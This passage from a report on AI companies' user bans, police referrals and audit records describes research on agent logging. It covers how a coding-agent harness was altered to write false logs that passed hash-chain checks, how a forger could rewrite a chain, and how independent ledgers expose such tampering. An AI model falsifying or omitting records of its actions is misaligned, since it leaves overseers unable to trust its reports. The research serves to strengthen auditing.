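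The province then sued OpenAI as well. It wants the company to pay for a replacement school, hand over the attacker's conversations and submit to independent audits, according to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the claim. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable or whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

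In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to adopt crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reports that officials thought the bill could take a year to pass and that setting up the new regulator could take another 18 months. On that timetable, the regulator would be ready around the end of 2028.

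*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a consultant's blog post (Brinsa, 2026), claims that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has made referrals, reporting two conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them involving an alleged threat against its chief executive. The post also claims that Anthropic has published no threshold for making these reports.

### Would a lower threshold save lives?

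People who plan attacks often tell somebody. A 2018 FBI study of 63 people who had carried out active shootings in the United States found that 56% had revealed their intentions to someone else. A chatbot may receive plans that no friend or teacher hears. The company doesn't have to establish guilt before reporting a user, because the police can check whether the person owns a gun or talk to their parents, which an employee reading a chat log can't do.

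Missing an attacker is also far worse than referring someone harmless. Suppose only one referral in 50 concerns a real attacker. Under the threshold rule, referring all 50 is still right if missing an attacker is at least 49 times as bad as sending police to someone harmless. Most people would accept that ratio for a school shooting.

Some referrals seem to have worked. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend in Florida. A court gave him eight years' probation, banned him from contacting her or owning guns, and made him wear an electronic tag, according to *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian article on bzh.life based on the German newspaper Bild.

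But the FBI study looked only at attackers, so it can't show how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone. The arithmetic also holds only if a police visit always stops the attack. If visits stop only one attack in four, a missed attack has to be 196 times as bad as a needless visit to justify a report, without counting visits that go badly wrong.

Sometimes the clearest warning comes too late for a company to act on it. According to Harrison Dupré, the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to switch off his gun's safety catch in his last message before two people died. He had earlier asked whether a shooting at the university would make the news. A referral based on the earlier question might have saved two lives, but a journalism student could ask the same thing.

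The opposing argument starts from the number of ill and distressed people who use chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of possible suicide planning. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, these groups contain about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. If one in a thousand of the first group wrote something violent in a given week, there would be more than 7,000 such cases a quarter, compared with the 200 or so that OpenAI now refers.

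Sending armed officers to people in that state is dangerous. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings suggests that about a fifth of those killed had a known mental illness. Even a well-meant call can end in a death. In Fort Worth, Texas, in 2019, a neighbour asked the police to check on a house because its front door was open, and an officer shot Atatiana Jefferson dead through her window. Very few police visits end in such a death, and nobody has published the outcomes of visits prompted by AI companies.

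An arrest can also do serious harm before anyone has tested the evidence. In Brazil, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI sent his side of the conversations without ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but investigators needed the replies to judge whether the chatbot was encouraging a fantasy.

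The threat of a police visit may also stop people from seeking help. The best evidence comes from therapy. After a 1976 California ruling, Tarasoff v. Regents, many American states required therapists to act when a patient threatened someone. In a 2014 study comparing states, the economist Edwards estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and a chatbot is not a therapist, but the result suggests that a rule meant to prevent killings could lead to more of them.

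OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says the company may involve law enforcement in rare cases when a young user is in acute distress. A suicidal teenager who has heard about this may decide not to tell anyone.

The kind of evidence matters more than the number of cases referred, although much of this disagreement is about the number. Professional threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. They look for steps towards an attack, such as getting a weapon or studying a building, and give less weight to how shocking the words are.

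Mint describes a Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT for hours. He uploaded photos of himself holding a gun, a map of his school, and pictures of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him to the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. The decision still looks wrong, because he had shown a weapon, a real place and real people. The lack of known violence since then doesn't make it right, just as Tumbler Ridge doesn't prove that companies should report every gory conversation to the police.

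OpenAI was right to stop expecting users to state a target, means and timing, since few attackers would disclose all three. But a company that drops those requirements should look for some other sign of preparation. It should also be cautious about citing its successes as a reason to refer more people, because the first 200 cases were presumably the most alarming and the next 200 will be weaker.

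A doubtful case could also go to a team of experts instead of a patrol officer. Virginia requires schools to have threat assessment teams that include people with expertise in counselling as well as law enforcement, and studies there have found that these teams resolve most threats without an arrest. Van Dort proposes a similar system in which technology companies would have to report serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide whether the police need to know. That would take the hardest decisions away from companies worried about their reputations.

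Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, objects to using online-harms law to make companies report more. An earlier Canadian bill deliberately exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. Finding dangerous chatbot users would require companies to monitor private conversations. OpenAI already scans conversations, so its users have less privacy to lose, but a legal duty to report could lead other companies to scan them too. If the law punished companies for missing threats but not for reporting needlessly, they would report almost anything.

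### Why child abuse reports are different

American companies must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible once they know about it. Large providers that fail to do so face fines of up to $850,000, with higher fines for repeat failures. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material. American law allows but doesn't require a company to tell the police about a threat of violence if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency. Van Dort contrasts this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to promptly report suspected threats to life or safety.

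The mandatory system is far larger. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic's 15,079 reports from the same period break down as follows:

| How Anthropic found it | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hash match with a known file | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |
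| Not explained | 254 | 2% |

These are counts of reports, not people. OpenAI notes in its child-safety report for early 2025 that it may file several reports about the same user or file.

Hash matches are the stronger evidence because someone has normally examined the original file and judged it illegal, so the software only has to recognise a copy. A match can still be wrong if the list of known files contains an error or if two different images produce similar hashes.

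When a classifier flags an image, nobody has judged that image before, and the output doesn't show why someone took it. A company therefore has good reason not to treat the output as a finding. It has equally good reason to use a classifier, because new material may show a child who is being abused now and so can matter more than old material.

In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed them up to Google, whose software flagged them as possible abuse material. He had only just taken the photographs, so they could not have been on any list of known abuse images. Google closed his account and reported him, and the police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and photographs. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in 2022.

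The investigator concluded that the father had committed no crime, but could not reach him to say so because Google had also cut off his email and phone number. Google refused to restore the account even after he sent it the police report. The classifier had been roughly right about what the pictures showed, but the error was about why they had been taken, which a question to the father or his doctor could have settled.

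A report should state whether it rests on a hash match or a classifier, and whether anyone at the company has opened the file. The second point can matter in court. In United States v. Wilson (2021), a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported after a hash match, because no Google employee had looked at them.

### What a referral procedure needs

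A company should write down its criteria and publish at least an outline of them. For violence, they could require a credible risk to a real person or place, reason to think it is urgent, and some sign of preparation or intent beyond a disturbing conversation. Reviewers should also have to consider whether the user is writing fiction, venting or ill. Illness doesn't rule out danger, but it may mean a crisis team should go with the police or instead of them. Pike's file would not meet these criteria, since it shows no threat to anyone and her firm hasn't yet had time to answer a question about its client.

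The reviewers need training in threat assessment and someone they can call at any hour. If two trained reviewers recommend a referral and their manager refuses, the manager should give written reasons and the case should go immediately to a senior person in another part of the company. If the allegations in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are true, this rule would have required a second review of that case.

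The company should limit what it sends to the police, but include enough to be fair to the user. The report should contain the messages that caused concern, the model's replies, enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense of them, and the details needed to find the person. It should also state how sure the company is that the account holder wrote the messages, and which innocent explanations it could not rule out. The company should not send the user's other conversations, such as those about divorce or debt. If the police want more, they can ask a judge.

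The company should record who decided, on what grounds, and exactly what it sent to whom. It should keep the same record when it decides against a referral, so that it can revisit close cases when the criteria change. If it later learns that a report was wrong, it should tell every agency that received it.

About a month after each referral, someone should ask the police whether they visited, found a weapon or a plan, or arrested anyone, and whether anybody got hurt. Police won't always answer, especially abroad. But even partial answers would show whether one referral in three involves a real danger or one in three hundred, and OpenAI's figure of 200 is compatible with either rate.

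## Records that let an action be reconstructed

Suppose the developer banned Joanna Pike by mistake, and her firm's lawyer asks about it four months later. By then, the analyst who proposed the ban has left, and the developer has replaced the classifier and rewritten the malware rule. The developer can explain the ban only if someone recorded enough at the time.

An auditor investigating the ban would want to know what the company did, in what context, whether it followed its own policy, who was responsible, and whether to trust the record. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) turn these questions into five properties that a system of AI agents needs before anyone can audit it. They were thinking of agents that send emails and query databases, but an agent that closes accounts needs the same properties.

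| Property | Main measures | How the record of a ban could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each | It lists the ban but not the messages behind it |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases, such as approvals and retries, in the record; how much is missing | It omits that a reviewer rejected the ban on Monday and someone resubmitted it on Tuesday |
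| Policy checkability | Share of rules an auditor can decide from the record; delay before a violation comes to light | It has no expiry date, so nobody can tell whether a suspension ran too long |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | It names the program that closed the account but not the analyst who told it to |
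| Evidence integrity | Strength of the protection against changes; time needed to check it | Any administrator can edit it unnoticed |

A log can record every action and still be of little use to an auditor. Suppose a company logs all 200 of its bans but records only three of the ten fields needed to reconstruct each one. The log covers 100% of the bans but only 30% of the required fields, so an auditor can do little more than count the bans.

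Nian and colleagues also prove that one missing field can make a class of rules undecidable. For example, a company may have a rule that whoever proposes a ban may not approve it. If the log stores the approver but not the proposer, an auditor can't tell whether a given ban followed the rule, however many bans are logged this way. If 5 of the company's 20 rules depend on the proposer's name, leaving out that field reduces the share of checkable rules from 100% to 75%.

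This result is admittedly not deep, but it suggests how to design a log. A company should write down its rules, list the fields each one needs, and only then decide what to record. This works for rules that a program can check, such as "a second analyst approved the suspension", but not for rules like "the analyst took the innocent explanations seriously".

### How far existing systems fall short

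*Auditable Agents* gives indirect evidence that current systems fall short. The researchers used Agent Audit, a program that looks for security flaws in source code without running it, on six prominent open-source agent projects. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

These are security flaws rather than gaps in logs. Nian and colleagues reasonably argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the count of 617 is uncertain. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

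There is more direct evidence that better records add little delay. A program called Aegis intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It checks each call against a policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a tamper-evident entry, which reveals any later changes. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while the model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Adding 8.3 milliseconds to each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would add about 26 hours in total, spread over half a year. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

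For cases where the log is missing altogether, the researchers tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, it scored only 22–24%, which is far too unreliable for deciding whom to blame, although rival methods scored at most about 4%. The company also has to build in the signal beforehand, and the signal can't show whether an action followed the rules.

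All three tools come from the researchers' own group, and nobody has used them together to audit one working system from start to finish. The tests cover only open-source software. OpenAI and Anthropic may keep much better internal records than these projects do, or worse ones.

### What a hash chain can and cannot expose

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels:

- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
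- Level 1, append-only: the system lets people add entries but not delete or reorder them. No mathematical check ties the entries together.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it.
- Level 3, signed: a digital signature also lets an outsider check who vouched for the entries, without relying on the company's own system.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented and shortened hashes:

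| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst 31 proposes a ban | none | a31f |
| 2 | Analyst 31 approves the ban | a31f | 7c90 |
| 3 | The program closes the account | 7c90 | e258 |

The same analyst proposed and approved the ban, which breaks the rules. Suppose someone tries to hide this by changing entry 2 to "Analyst 58 approves the ban". The hash of entry 2 is now 15d4, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c90, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will see that somebody has changed the log.

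A more careful forger would put 15d4 into entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash too, giving b06a. The whole chain would then pass verification, and the forgery could be detected only if someone outside the forger's control had kept a copy of the old final hash, e258. A signature makes this forgery harder unless the forger also has the signing key. Signing an old log doesn't make its earlier history trustworthy, because nobody can tell whether the entries were changed before the log was signed.

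A chain also can't reveal that an event was never logged. If the firm sent in the hospital's letter between entries 1 and 2 and nobody logged it, all the hashes would still match. They would also match if an entry was false when it was written.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a coding agent. They changed its harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, to write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false logs passed the hash-chain check.

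Records can also omit actions by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, or one with an argument SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply without logging the reply or the rejection. Its records lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate log.

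### Why someone else has to keep a record

Companies often claim that a person approves every serious action. Anthropic, for example, told Belo, a money-transfer company whose accounts it suspended and later restored, that staff had reviewed the signals against the company. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines what it would take to check such claims. The claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will decide. The auditor can then find that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not settle it.

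Zhao and colleagues prove that records written only by the party under audit, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, can never support a claim such as "a person approved every ban". Suppose an enforcement team made 100 bans last month, all approved by a person, and logged each one. If it had also made a 101st ban without approval and left it out of the log, the auditor would receive the same 100 entries. Confirming the claim would be wrong in the second case and rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the entries doesn't help, because all 100 signatures are valid in both cases.

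If the only record that analyst 58 clicked "approve" is in the company's enforcement software, that record would look the same whether she clicked the button or the software filled it in.

Disproving the claim is much easier, because one ban with no matching approval is enough if the approval log is independent and complete for that period. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval, which contradicts the claim. For another, the server's log for that hour is lost, so the auditor should answer "undecidable" and report the lost log as a separate failing. The agent's signed log also lists only three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway recorded four.

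For bans, the independent records could come from the server that employees sign in to, the program that changes accounts and the outside service that delivers notices. The auditor would compare these records to check that every closed account has an approval and that every ban in the log matches a closed account.

There is good evidence that this kind of comparison works. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between harness and model in a ledger outside the harness's control, then used a program to compare the ledger with the harness's records. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In a separate set, three people read each record without the ledger. They recognised only 37% of the altered records by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. The records came from coding tasks in a research sandbox, and a company's enforcement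 system would be messier.

Zhao and colleagues count records kept by another team in the same company as independent if the audited team can't alter them. Records from a separately run sign-in server can show that an enforcement team faked approvals, but they don't protect against a company that has decided to mislead a regulator. One remedy is to send an outside auditor the log's latest hash every day, which makes old entries hard to rewrite. Banned users also hold useful evidence, because a genuine ban notice with no matching entry in the company's log shows that the log is incomplete. This doesn't work for restrictions that the company never discloses.

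Even perfect records can't show what an approver understood. They can show what was on her screen and for how long.

### A record for Joanna Pike's case

The record below covers a pause on Pike's account. In this version her firm needs the hospital's permission to answer the developer's question, so it misses the first day's deadline and a second analyst renews the pause once. All the details are invented.

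| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Pike's login at her firm; the other 29 logins keep working | Account system |
| Link to a person | The name and work email are Pike's; the card is her firm's; nobody has ruled out another user of her laptop | Account system; analyst |
| Rule and version | Malware rule, version 12, clause on self-spreading code; exempts work a client has authorised | Policy library |
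| Evidence | 46 messages with the model's replies, 12–14 October | Conversation store |
| Innocent explanations | The account belongs to a security firm; question about a client sent, no answer yet | Analyst |
| Model version | Classifier 4.2 raised the flag; also the version of the model Pike was using | Classifier service |
| Score and threshold | Score 0.97, pause threshold 0.95; at the last check, 8.7% of flagged accounts belonged to violators | Classifier service |
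| Proposer | Software for the pause; analyst 31 for the renewal | Sign-in server |
| Approver | Nobody for the first 24 hours, as the rules allow; analyst 58 for the renewal, 15 October, 20:31 | Sign-in server |
| What the approver saw | All 46 messages and the unanswered question; the score only after she had given her own view; file open for 14 minutes | Review software |
| Duration | Began 14 October, 21:14; due to expire 16 October, 21:14; ended 16 October, 10:40 | Program that changes accounts |
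| Notice | Delivered to Pike and her firm's administrator, 14 October, 21:15 | Outside email service |
| Appeal | Hospital's letter arrived 16 October, 10:05; analyst 12, new to the case, ended the pause and marked the flags as false positives | Appeals system |

The approver field contains "nobody" for the first day rather than being left blank. An auditor who finds a blank can't tell whether nobody approved the action or the approval wasn't recorded, a problem that Nian and colleagues also raise. The record should include failed attempts for the same reason. An auditor would want to know if the detection agent had first proposed a permanent ban and the program had refused it.

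Of all the fields, a company is most likely to leave out the one that records what the approver saw, although it would show what Belo's first reviewer read.

The evidence field should point to the messages themselves, even if an AI model has summarised them. Dai and colleagues asked three models to read agents' records and estimate what share of their own evidence rested on something other than the agent's word. The models overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points.

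### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, track its performance after release, and monitor it in use.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That period is subject to other law, particularly on personal data, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

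The postponement of the Act's two-person check on biometric matches also covers these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The earlier date applies to law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

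The duties probably don't cover the classifier that flagged Pike, because banning customers from a chatbot is not one of the listed fields. They probably would cover software her firm used to decide whether to dismiss her, or software a welfare agency used to decide whether to stop someone's payments.

Even where the duties apply, Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Standards bodies are working on more detailed guidance, and an international standard on AI logging reached its final draft stage in August 2026. The six-month legal minimum for keeping records is also short. Under the authorisation table proposed earlier, a banned user can ask for a fresh review after a year, when a company that kept only the minimum would have no records left to review.

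### Keeping the record without exposing Pike

A record this detailed could harm Pike. It contains working ransomware, details of a hospital's defences and three evenings of her conversations, all filed under an accusation of crime. A thief or a nosy employee could do a lot of damage with it. Nian and colleagues accept that full audit records can conflict with the data protection principle of collecting no more than necessary, and they don't claim to have resolved that conflict.

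In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) suggest limiting what each record may be used for, how long it is kept and who can read it. Different people would get different views of the same record, all with the same case number, so that the explanation Pike receives stays consistent with what the auditor reads.

| Reader | What they see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Pike | The measure, the rule, the messages at issue, the dates, whether a person reviewed them, and how to appeal | Analysts' names; details that would help someone evade the classifier |
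| The developer's staff | The whole case file while the case is open | Her unrelated conversations; the file after the case closes, unless they log a reason |
| The auditor | Complete files for a sample of cases, plus the independent records | Names of users and analysts, unless a particular question requires them |

Companies are most likely to neglect Pike's view. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found a clear description of monitoring or activity logs in 37, but a clear way for someone to challenge an action in only one, which was about AI design in general. A single researcher did most of the classifying, and the systems may have controls that nobody has described publicly. Still, people seem to have built these logs mainly to help developers fix bugs.

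Pike also needs a way to know that her view comes from the same log that the auditor checks. A Merkle tree can provide this by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs until a single top hash stands for the whole log. In a log of 10,000 entries, the developer can prove that Pike's entry is included by giving her 14 hashes, without showing her anybody else's case. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) built such a log for AI agents and measured these proofs at 448 bytes. As Zhang acknowledges, someone with full control of the computer could still rebuild the tree, so Pike and the auditor must get the top hash from a source outside the developer's control.

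The company can delete messages and still keep a log that nobody can alter. The chain can hold a hash of each message combined with a random number, with the messages and numbers kept in a separate store. The company can then delete both without breaking the chain. The random number stops anyone from working out a short message by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

Once the messages are deleted, nobody can check whether they broke the rule. If a pause ended in the user's favour, ninety days is probably long enough to keep them, except for a small random sample kept longer to measure errors. For a permanent ban, the company should keep them at least until the one-year review, and longer if the user asks. The dates, rule version and approvals are much less sensitive, so the company could keep them for several years.

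Once analyst 12 has cleared the flags on Pike's account, they should stay out of any later case file, because a reviewer who sees ten old flags will find it hard to ignore them. An auditor still needs them as evidence that the classifier wrongly flags malware analysts.

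## Notice, reasons and appeal

The hospital's letter can clear Joanna Pike only if the developer tells her what she supposedly did and someone reads her reply. Otherwise, a mistaken ban will stand however good the records are. People disagree about how much notice and review a company owes its users, but American courts have a well-known method for deciding how much a government owes.

### Weighing how much process to give

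In 1972 officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctors. They gave him their reasons and let him reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the interest at stake for the person;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
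- the burden of those safeguards on the government, including cost and staff time.

The Court thought medical reports were fairly reliable evidence and a hearing for everyone would be expensive. Eldridge could have a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, although the wait for one was typically more than a year. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the family had already lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

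Economists often read the Court's test as a formula, though the Court gave none. Under this reading, a safeguard is justified if the loss from a wrongful decision, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of error, exceeds the cost of the safeguard. Suppose a wrongful ban would cost Pike, her firm and the hospital $20,000, and asking her for an explanation first cuts the chance of error from 10% to 4%. Asking is worth $1,200 on average, far more than the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time. If a wrongful ban on a day-old account costs its owner $2, the same reduction in error is worth 12 cents.

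This test does not bind an AI developer, because constitutional due process limits governments, not private companies. Writers on automated decisions borrow it because they can use it to judge what a safeguard would achieve in a particular kind of case, without requiring a full hearing for everyone.

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) applied the test to American agencies that had handed decisions to software. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to record the rules their software applied, and hearing officers to explain any reliance on its output. She also argued that the test, as usually applied, undervalues challenges to software, because one successful challenge can expose a fault that affects thousands of people. If Pike's appeal revealed that the malware rule misclassifies authorised work, fixing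 the rule would help everyone else in her trade.

There are two good objections to borrowing the test. The first is that a judge does the weighing in court, whereas a company would weigh its own costs against somebody else's losses. The second comes from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who complained in 1976 that the test counts only a hearing's value for accuracy and leaves out the dignity of being heard. A man accused of posting child abuse images has a strong interest in learning the accusation and answering it, even if his answer wouldn't change the result. Both objections support a fixed minimum of notice and reply for any serious measure, with the weighing used only to decide what to add.

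### The Digital Services Act, step by step

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a minimum of this kind for many online services.

1. **Reasons (Article 17).** A hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users, must send a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts someone for illegal content or for breaking its terms. The statement has to cover the measure and its duration, the facts, the rule and why it applies, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. It is due by the time the restriction starts. The service need not send one if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume advertising.
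2. **Internal complaint (Article 20).** An online platform, meaning a hosting service that also spreads users' content to the public, must accept free complaints for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. It must give reasons for the outcome and reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay.
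3. **Outside dispute settlement (Article 21).** The user may take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex cases. The platform must take part in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind it. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The user can still go to court.

Articles 20 and 21 exempt small companies, and neither applies to a service just because it has a search engine. The second point matters for chatbots because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*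 (Stan, 2026) explains that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, but not the conversational part.

The designation brings risk assessments, independent audits and access for researchers from January 2027. An auditor might use these to ask about wrongful bans, but they don't give a banned user a new way to appeal. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* points out that Reddit and Roblox, designated on the same day, count as very large platforms because their users spread content to the public.

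The table applies the Act's definitions to a typical chatbot. It is an interpretation that no court has confirmed.

| Part of the service | Likely category | Reasons (Art. 17) | Complaint and outside body (Arts. 20–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Search engine | No | No |
| Private conversations in a saved history | Possibly hosting | If it is hosting | No, because nothing goes to the public |
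| A public directory of chatbots that users have built | Platform, unless it is only a minor feature | Yes | Yes |

Sources differ on ChatGPT's duties before the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024, while Business Standard also mentions the duties of platforms. Since Pike's conversations were private, she could probably claim a statement of reasons at most. If she lived in the EU, the data protection rules on automated decisions might still give her the right to human intervention and to contest the ban.

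Even where the Act clearly applies, users complain that the reasons are useless. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that Meta often tells people only that they broke a rule, without saying which one. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts because they were linked to a Facebook account that Meta had closed. The appeal link led to a page stating that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he had not submitted any. Meta says it gives reasons as the Act requires. It did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a human always checks an appeal.

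### The Oversight Board's first account ban

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent account ban. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted the pictures, described earlier, of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Nobody at Meta reviewed those posts until the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a different post, which insulted her. It identified the threats and closed the account only after her second complaint.

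The Oversight Board upheld the ban because it considered the pictures credible threats to shoot the journalist, made to a large audience that might act on them. The owner had also kept breaking the rules despite repeated warnings and restrictions. On these facts, the Board found that a ban was the least intrusive way to keep her safe.

The delay had exposed her to what the Oversight Board called "intolerable risk". It was also unfair to the account's owner, since earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour. Fast enforcement and fair treatment of the accused did not conflict in this case, although they are often presented as opposites.

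Meta's written rules were confusing too. One page listed a 30-day restriction on posting after five strikes, and another listed it after ten. Neither page explained that Instagram has no such restriction and relies mainly on the ban on live broadcasts described earlier. That ban has no effect on users with 1,000 followers or fewer, who can't broadcast live.

Most of the more than 750 public comments came from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many reported rejections within moments of appealing. The Oversight Board treated these accounts as anecdotal, but used them to draw up five principles for social media companies:

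1. Publish clear rules on bans, including the number of violations that leads to one.
2. Give detailed reasons, including the role of automation and of any government request, and keep them available after the ban.
3. Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
4. Let users appeal in writing, and give priority to human review of borderline cases.
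5. Publish figures on bans, broken down by rule, region and language.

The third could also spread mistakes. If a platform wrongly labels someone a violent threat, others may close that person's accounts without looking at the evidence. Any such programme would need a way to send out corrections.

The Oversight Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, so Meta had none to answer, although news reports often call these principles recommendations. Meta did not reply when the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ asked whether it would follow the principles anyway, according to FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026).

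Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism* reports that Meta is only partly carrying out several recommendations, though these seem to come from earlier cases. In one of them, from October 2025, the Board called for a different person to review each appeal. Meta objected that extending this to more of its processes could create an "increased operational burden".

McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board still has no mandate to take account appeals directly from users. The Oversight Board describes another referral from Meta in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had banned an Instagram account for its name and its profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders, although the account had posted nothing else. The Board expects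 to make formal recommendations in its later account cases, so this case could produce the first.

### How appeals failed in 2025 and 2026

Several of the worst cases began with an accusation of child exploitation. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that collects news reports, describes the case of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician. Meta closed her business account in June 2025 over a video showing her and her daughter. She appealed almost at once, but Meta rejected the appeal. After ABC News contacted Meta, the company restored the account and admitted it had "got this wrong".

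Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, she sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Lauren Anderson, a professor in Denver, also describes a hacked profile and an immediate rejection, though nobody has confirmed her story. In cases like these, the evidence that would clear the owner is in the login records, so an appeal that looks only at the images will miss it.

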